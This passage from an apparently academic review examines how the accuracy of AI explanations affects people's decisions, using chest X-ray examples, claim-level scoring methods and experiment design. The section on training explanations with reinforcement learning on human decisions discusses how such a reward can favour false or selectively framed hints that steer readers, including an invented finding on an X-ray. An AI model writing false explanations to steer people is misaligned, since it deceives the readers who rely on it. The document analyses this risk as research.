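How much this matters depends on how many errors readers notice and how often the AI is right. If the doctor notices only one error in five, the errors raise team accuracy from 70% to only 72%. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor notices every error, the doctor reaches 88.5% by rejecting advice with flawed explanations and 95% once the errors are removed, because most of the flawed explanations now accompany right advice. By the general condition, greater explanation accuracy would do net harm with such an AI only if it raised acceptance of wrong advice by more than 19 times as much as it raised acceptance of right advice. The objection is therefore most serious when an unreliable system has careful readers, or when accepting wrong advice does great harm.

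The objection also doesn't give developers a reason to leave errors in explanations on purpose. Leaving errors only in the explanations of wrong advice would work best, bringing the doctor in the first example to 88%, but a developer who could tell which advice was wrong would correct the advice instead.

#### Completeness and learning

A defender of accuracy can reply that the woman's explanation misled the doctor because it was incomplete, and that including the raised diaphragm and what it implies would have exposed the error. On this view, explanations should be complete as well as accurate, and the third premise should refer to all the evidence relevant to the decision.

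This reply works for the woman because her film contains evidence against pneumonia, but it doesn't work when all the available evidence favours the wrong conclusion. Suppose an AI predicts that a diligent student will pass, and the student then fails. A complete and accurate account of the student's record would have made the prediction more convincing. The reader could reasonably accept the advice and still make the wrong decision.

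Complete accounts are also hard to get in practice. A system that recognised the raised diaphragm and knew its meaning would often have given the right diagnosis, so the systems that most need to give a complete account are the least able to. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5's accurate description of overinflated lungs on an X-ray that it called normal. Asking a model for reasons against its own answer, as Palod and colleagues did, may draw out such evidence, but the model may instead offer generic doubts and omit the one finding that matters. A complete account may also be too long for anyone to read, and its reader still has to weigh the evidence correctly.

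Another reply is that false statements harm people's learning even when they expose wrong advice. The buildings experiment is weak evidence that people absorb false reasons. This gives developers a reason to care about accuracy, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it changes the aim from better decisions now to better understanding later. A medical school could reasonably prefer accurate explanations even if they led to slightly worse decisions by its students today, since those students will later read X-rays without the AI.

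When an AI is usually right, more accurate explanations will probably improve decisions on average. They are also better for learning, even when the advice is wrong. But they can make individual decisions worse, and even if every explanation is completely accurate, the explanations can be useless for telling right advice from wrong.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers could train a model to write whatever explanations lead to better decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, for the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post. Each explanation lists two to six hints that begin with "Look for" and point to features of the post, without giving a verdict.

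The method has three main steps. First, Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read posts with hints from existing models and were right only 51.3% of the time. Next, they used these decisions to train a simulator, a small network that predicts how likely people are to say "AI" when they see a given post with given hints. Finally, they had a language model, Qwen 3.6, write eight sets of hints for each new post and adjusted it towards those that scored best. The score was

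reward = log(predicted chance that a person decides correctly)

with small penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model.

They then tested the result on 1,277 new participants and 678 new posts. The table gives people's estimated accuracy with some of the alternatives.

| Explanations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Untrained model | 51.2% |
| Trained on which explanations people prefer | 54.0% |
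| Trained on whether the model's own answer is right | 54.7% |
| Trained on decisions by an AI posing as a participant | 55.2% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8% |

The trained hints helped people tell AI-written posts from human-written ones. Without hints, people called both kinds "AI" about 45% of the time. With the trained hints, they called 61% of AI-written posts and 33% of human-written posts "AI", a d′ of about 0.7. Training on people's preferences produced hints that people preferred to those from existing models in 62% of comparisons, but it improved their decisions much less. The method also raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7% on a second task, identifying an American politician's party from a short speech.

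The hints seem to have worked largely by implying an answer. Shu and colleagues used another model to classify whether each set of hints suggested a human or an AI author. For AI-written posts, the trained hints suggested an AI 81% of the time, compared with less than 40% for every other method. People mostly followed the suggestion, identifying 65% of AI-written posts when the hints suggested an AI and 37% when they suggested a human.

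Accurate hints can push readers toward either answer. In one AI-written post, a student asks for help with a project and adds that nobody needs to do it for them. The trained model's hint was to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" like this one, which makes the post sound machine-written. The model trained on an AI's decisions presented the same sentence as a sign of "clear boundaries regarding academic integrity", which makes the post sound like an honest student's work. Both descriptions are fair. Training had changed which true details the model included and how it described them.

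So training on decisions does not ensure accuracy. The reward does not directly penalize false hints, so a false hint that leads people to the right answer scores as highly as a true one. Factual errors do occur in this kind of text. For example, an untrained model quoted a job seeker as being in the "third and hopefully final year" of unemployment where the post had "fourth". Shu and colleagues did not measure how often the trained hints contained such errors.

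Readers have the post in front of them and may distrust hints that misquote it, which could provide some protection. But the simulator would have to learn that distrust from their decisions, and people often miss errors. If the model were explaining an X-ray to someone who isn't a radiologist, there would be even less to stop it from inventing a finding that steers them to the right diagnosis.

The method also requires the right answer during training. In use, the model has to infer who wrote the post, and when it is wrong, its training leads it to write the hints most likely to steer people to the wrong answer. About a fifth of its hints for AI-written posts still pointed towards a human author. A developer who wants both good decisions and true explanations would have to check separately that the hints are accurate, for example by giving no reward to any hint that misdescribes the post.

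## How to measure explanation quality in studies with people

An experiment on explanations needs to measure both how accurate each explanation is and how it affects readers' decisions. Researchers can score accuracy before anyone takes part, but they have to observe people's decisions to measure the effect. An explanation's score is the same whether it accompanies a right or a wrong diagnosis, so researchers can't use the score alone to tell how the explanation affects decisions in each case. They also can't tell from decisions alone which quality of the explanation influenced people.

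### Scoring one explanation in three ways

Suppose the AI labels the X-ray of the woman with the collapsed lung "pneumonia" and makes five claims in support.

| Claim | True? | Relevant to the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| There is an opacity at the base of the right lung | Yes | Yes, though a collapsed lung can also cause one |
| There is no fluid around the lungs | Yes | Slightly |
| The heart is a normal size | Yes | No |
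| The ribs are intact | Yes | No |
| There is a catheter in a central vein | No | No |

An expert rating gives one number for the whole text. Three radiologists might give this one a 6, a 5 and a 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, for an average of 4.7. The 6 could come from someone who cares mostly about the opacity, and the 3 from someone alarmed by the invented catheter. Experts can allow for relevance and omissions without a written rule, but readers can't tell from the average whether they did. The ratings that Kayser and colleagues used also partly reflect how well the text fits the label.

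A right-or-wrong label is cruder. Morrison and colleagues counted a bird explanation as incorrect if it had even one false detail. By that rule, the woman's explanation would get the same label whether one of its claims was false or all five. Several members of the team sorted the explanations separately, discussed the doubtful ones, and dropped any they could not agree on. Labels are convenient for an experiment, but dropping those cases leaves explanations that are more clearly right or wrong than the ones people usually meet.

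The third method is to score each claim separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each against a chosen source:

score = claims the source supports / all claims

Checked against the X-ray, the woman's explanation scores 4/5, or 80%. Min and colleagues developed the method for biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so scoring whole sentences would have lost much of the detail.

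### What the share of true claims leaves out

Small changes to the woman's explanation show how little the score depends on what matters for her diagnosis.

| Change | Label | Share of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | Incorrect | 4/5 = 80% |
| Correct the catheter claim, but put the opacity in the left lung | Incorrect | 4/5 = 80% |
| Delete the catheter claim | Correct | 4/4 = 100% |
| Add that the right side of the diaphragm is raised | Incorrect | 5/6 = 83% |
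| Add that the collarbones are intact | Incorrect | 5/6 = 83% |
| Add five true remarks about her bones | Incorrect | 9/10 = 90% |

If the explanation moves the opacity to the wrong lung, it loses its only real reason for the diagnosis, but the score stays at 80%. The raised diaphragm would point a doctor to the right diagnosis, yet mentioning it adds no more to the score than mentioning the collarbones. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to delete the mention of the catheter, but that removes a useful warning.

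Min and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats every fact as equally important and that a system can raise its score by stating fewer facts. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, sets out the same assumptions, which are reasonable for checking a biography against a Wikipedia page but much less so for an X-ray that specialists read differently.

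Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add a measure of omission. They collect documents on the subject, have a language model extract the facts a good answer might include, and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into an importance score. Then

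weighted recall = importance of the facts the text includes / importance of all the facts on the list

For the woman, the list might give the opacity and the raised diaphragm an importance of 1 each, the absence of fluid 0.5, and the heart and ribs 0.25 each, for a total of 3. Her explanation covers everything but the diaphragm, so its weighted recall is 2/3, or 67%. Mentioning the diaphragm would raise this to 100%, while mentioning the collarbones would not change it because they aren't on the list.

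Measuring recall requires a list of the findings an explanation should mention, and for an X-ray, whoever writes the list has to know the case well. This is less of a problem in an experiment than in a hospital, because the researchers already know the right diagnosis. An explanation of wrong advice will tend to leave out the findings that count against the advice, so recall will usually be lower when the advice is wrong. Researchers should therefore report recall and the share of true claims separately. Jafari and colleagues also combine the two in a measure called F1.

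### Who splits and checks the claims

The score also depends on how the explanation is divided into claims. "There is an opacity at the base of the left lung" can be counted as one false claim about the woman, or as a true claim (she has an opacity) and a false one (it is on the left). *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a mistake in which a system doesn't split a statement with several parts, and then accepts all of it on evidence for only some of the parts.

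Language models now do well at splitting text into separate claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. Researchers can also automate part of this check with *DecMetrics* (2025), which includes a score for whether the claims together cover everything in the original statement.

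Checking the claims is harder, and annotators sometimes disagree. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biographies to two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which system had written the text. Given how often each label occurred, this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.50, but they were judging whether the advice was right, not how accurate the explanations were. This difference doesn't show that claim-by-claim scoring produces better agreement, since a date of birth is much easier to check than a shadow on a lung. Averaging ratings can also hide disagreement, because 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as 1, 4 and 7.

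Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version in which a language model checks each fact against Wikipedia passages. Its scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. That is accurate enough for ranking AI systems, but researchers running an experiment on explanations need to know which texts contain the errors, and an average can be right even when many individual judgements are wrong. For example, if 60 of 100 claims are true, and the model rejects ten of the true ones and accepts ten of the false ones, the score is still 60%.

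A language model can also only judge a claim against the evidence it has. Jafari and colleagues tested biographies of the same 183 people as Min and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini scored 13%, compared with 58% for the much older ChatGPT in the human evaluation. The newer model is very unlikely to have been so much worse. Most of the claims that failed were "not supported" by the retrieved documents, and far fewer contradicted them, so the low score probably reflects gaps in the evidence. "Unsupported" should not count as "false" when the judge has seen only part of the record. With X-rays, the judge may also describe findings it hasn't seen, as the models that Asadi and colleagues tested did.

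For a medical experiment, the safest procedure is probably to have a model split each explanation into separate claims and have at least two specialists check every claim against the film without seeing the advice. This way, they judge whether a claim is true separately from whether it fits the advice. They can then see the advice and judge whether the claims would support it if they were true, and which important findings are missing.

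### How much a difference in score matters to people

Even a perfect accuracy score would not show how much accuracy readers need. The best test of how much they need is Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted parts of graphs. It concerns whether the highlighting is faithful, not whether statements are true, but its method would also work for text.

Participants saw line graphs with random bumps and dips. The simulated AI's classification depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and the highlighting marked that stretch with varying accuracy. Participants predicted the classification of 20 graphs and learned the answer each time, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

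| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drops from 100% to 70% and 55% had clear effects, but the effect of the drop to 85% was uncertain. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Reporting this as "no difference" would be a mistake, because a loss of more than ten points remains possible.

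There was no significant further drop between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They suggest that people can no longer learn the rule below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But people at 70% already scored only 4.4 points above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. On an easier task, scores might have dropped between 70% and 55%.

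Participants also fell into two groups. With fully faithful highlighting, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classifications correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% faithful, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly. The averages alone don't show that less faithful explanations mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the 55% version was useless or misleading. The simulated AI was also always right. Baer and colleagues propose that a later study vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

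### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easy, and most experimenters do it. In the same experiment, 59% of people with fully faithful highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% agreed, although those groups hardly did better than guessing. Participants' five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but at most 0.24 with how well participants predicted, so the ratings seem to measure a general impression of the explanations. The doctors and students who read chest X-rays likewise preferred text to heat maps, although the text did not make them more accurate.

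Ratings do have a use, since people who dislike a system may stop using it. But they measure trust, not reliance.

People's decisions can also be a misleading measure if researchers don't separate right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, some participants saw only the AI's verdict on a price. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Overall accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest version and 66.9% with the richest. With the richest, people followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Their d′, the measure of discernment, hardly changed (about 0.3 to 0.4), so accuracy rose mainly because people agreed with the AI more.

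### A distance that hides direction

Morrison and colleagues did separate the two kinds of advice, using RAIR for right advice and RSR for wrong. They then combined the results into a measure they call Deception of Reliance (DoR). Writing C for correct explanations and I for incorrect ones,

DoR = √[(RAIR_C − RAIR_I)² + (RSR_C − RSR_I)²]

This measure is the straight-line distance between two points on a graph with RAIR on one axis and RSR on the other. For experts who saw photographs, correct explanations raised RAIR by 0.16 and lowered RSR by 0.28. The distance is √(0.16² + 0.28²), or about 0.32.

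Squaring removes the signs, so very different results give the same figure.

| Change in RAIR | Change in RSR | What correct explanations did | DoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.16 | −0.28 | Made people follow more advice, right and wrong | 0.32 |
| +0.16 | +0.28 | Improved decisions on both | 0.32 |
| −0.16 | +0.28 | Made people follow less advice, right and wrong | 0.32 |
| −0.16 | −0.28 | Worsened decisions on both | 0.32 |

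Only the case in the first row occurred. The distance for non-experts with photographs was 0.26, slightly smaller than the experts' 0.32, but it came almost entirely from right advice, while most of the experts' distance came from wrong advice.

A distance also can't be negative, so random variation always pushes it above zero. If correctness had no effect and each of the two differences had a standard error of 0.1, the distance would average about 0.13. The values for text were 0.11 for experts and 0.06 for non-experts, so they are not evidence of an effect.

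Reporting the two differences with their signs is better. Anyone who needs a single number can use team accuracy, which requires deciding how common each situation is. With the experts' figures, correct photographs would raise team accuracy only if cases where only the AI was initially right outnumbered cases where only the person was initially right by more than 1.75 to 1 (0.28/0.16).

### Testing whether two effects differ

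Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice can lead readers to mistake a non-significant change for no effect. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was significant (p = .007). The share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant (p = .515). These results don't establish that explanations helped people accept right advice without affecting how they handled wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues call the effect "more targeted" in their discussion, though they also warn that it doesn't show better discernment.

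One effect can be significant and another not without any significant difference between them. To compare them, researchers need an interaction test, which works as follows:

1. Express both results as the same behaviour. Rejecting 40.0% and 37.7% of wrong advice means following 60.0% and 62.3% of it. So explanations raised following by 4.7 points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice.
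2. Convert the changes to log-odds, the scale of the statistical model. They come to about 0.23 and 0.09.
3. Subtract one from the other, which gives a difference of about 0.14.
4. Work out how uncertain the difference is. The standard errors were 0.087 and 0.141, and for separate sets of decisions they combine as √(0.087² + 0.141²), or about 0.17.
5. Divide the difference by its standard error. The result is less than 1, and it would need to be about 2 to be significant.

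The paper's own test gives p = .387 (p = .404 in another passage), so the explanations may simply have made people follow all advice a little more.

The results don't establish whether people rejected wrong advice less or more often. Only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice, so the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. The study would have needed about 2,500 participants, roughly ten times its 240, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of the size observed.

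The meaning of the test also depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts whether people follow the advice, the interaction measures a change in discernment. If it predicts whether they decide correctly, as in the chest X-ray experiment, the effect for wrong advice changes sign, and the interaction measures a change in people's willingness to follow advice. For the used-car explanations, this second interaction would be about 0.23 + 0.09 = 0.32, with a p-value close to .05, but it would be evidence of persuasion rather than better discernment.

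### When people get used to the AI

Most experiments last less than an hour, but people may treat explanations differently after a month. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants got faster during the session but slowed down whenever a new type of explanation appeared. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

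They define four effects, illustrated here with invented numbers. Doctors without an AI get 70% of films right, doctors using one for the first time get 75%, and doctors who have used it for a month get 68%. The immediate effect is +5 points, the habituation effect is −7, and the overall effect after a month is their sum, −2. A trial with one short session would measure something close to +5. If the doctors who have used the AI for a month then lose it and get 66% right, the "skilling" effect is −4, because doctors who never had it get 70%.

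Many trials randomise each decision instead of each person, so that the same doctor sometimes has the AI's help and sometimes doesn't. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the result if habits carry over. In their model of people who grow more willing to agree with an AI, the estimate in a long trial is off by

−(1 − s) × (2a − 1) × h

where s is the share of decisions with help, a is the AI's accuracy, and h is how much full habituation raises agreement. With help on half the decisions, an AI that is right 75% of the time and an h of 20 points, the trial underestimates the overall effect by 5 points. Someone who gets help half the time develops only half the habit.

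Wang and Baiocchi propose having some people use the AI throughout, some never, and others start or stop at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many people. In their simulations with growing agreement, it estimated the overall effect with smaller errors than randomising each decision did, once there were enough participants. That took about 175 participants if habits carried over strongly and about 3,700 if they carried over weakly. The mathematics covers advice given as a single recommendation. They expect the same concepts to apply to free text from language models, but have not worked out that case.

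### A design for the missing experiment

An experiment on the factual accuracy of explanations could use 144 chest X-rays with known diagnoses. For 120 of them, the researchers would prepare a correct label, a plausible wrong label, an accurate text and an inaccurate text, and they could pair either text with either label. For example, one woman's X-ray could be labeled "collapsed lung" or "pneumonia". The accurate text would describe the opacity in her right lung, and the inaccurate text would invent an opacity in her left lung and a catheter. Because an opacity can support either diagnosis, each text would fit both labels about equally well.

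The researchers would randomly assign doctors to see AI labels with texts, labels alone, or no AI. Everyone would read 24 films a week for five weeks. Each week, the label would be right on 18 films and wrong on six, and half of the texts in each of these two sets would be accurate. The researchers would randomly choose which films got a wrong label or an inaccurate text for each doctor. In the sixth week, everyone would read the remaining 24 films without AI.

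| Element | What it rules out | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy varies independently of whether the label is right | Accurate texts look helpful because they usually come with right labels | In real systems, false statements are often a clue that the advice is wrong |
| A group that sees labels alone | The label's influence passes for the text's, or a benefit of true text passes for a harm of false text | A bare label may seem odd to doctors who are used to explanations |
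| Labels are right 75% of the time, and doctors know it | Doctors differ in how reliable they suppose the AI to be | Users seldom know the figure, and a good system may err much less often |
| The same films appear in every condition | Easier films make one kind of text look better | The researchers must invent errors on films that a real system would read correctly |
| An unaided test, with a group that never had the AI | Copying the label passes for learning | Doctors who keep the system may never have to work without it |
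| Five weekly sessions with the same kind of help | The novelty of the AI produces the effect | Busy doctors may drop out, and five weeks is still short |

Doctors would answer only once, after seeing the label, as they would at work. This means RAIR and RSR can't be measured, but randomly assigning labels and texts to films already separates the AI's influence from the doctors' own skill.

The main analysis should predict whether doctors follow the label. If accurate text helps with right advice and misleads with wrong advice, doctors who see it will follow the label more often in both cases. The interaction between the text's accuracy and the label's correctness will show whether accuracy also helps doctors tell right labels from wrong ones. With 100 doctors in the text group, the study would collect 3,000 decisions on wrong labels, over 120 films. The chest X-ray experiment had about 510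 such decisions with text alone, on 24 films.

The most artificial part of the design is that the accuracy of the text doesn't depend on whether the label is right, but researchers can partly correct for this afterwards. Suppose doctors follow right labels 90% of the time when the text is accurate and 80% when it is inaccurate, and follow wrong labels 60% of the time when the text is accurate and 45% when it is inaccurate. Suppose also that a real system labels 75% of films correctly, and that its text is inaccurate for 10% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones. Doctors using it would follow 89% of right labels and 51% of wrong ones, for a team accuracy of 79.0%. If every text were corrected, team accuracy would fall to 77.5%. Researchers could use this calculation to test whether removing errors from the text makes decisions worse.

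This calculation assumes that doctors would respond to an error in the real system as they did in the experiment. If doctors in the experiment learned the right diagnosis after every film, they would gradually discover that errors in these texts were unrelated to errors in the labels, and would be right to ignore the errors in the texts. The researchers should therefore withhold the diagnoses until the end. In a hospital, doctors sometimes learn the right diagnosis, and could come to take false statements more seriously than any participant in this experiment would.
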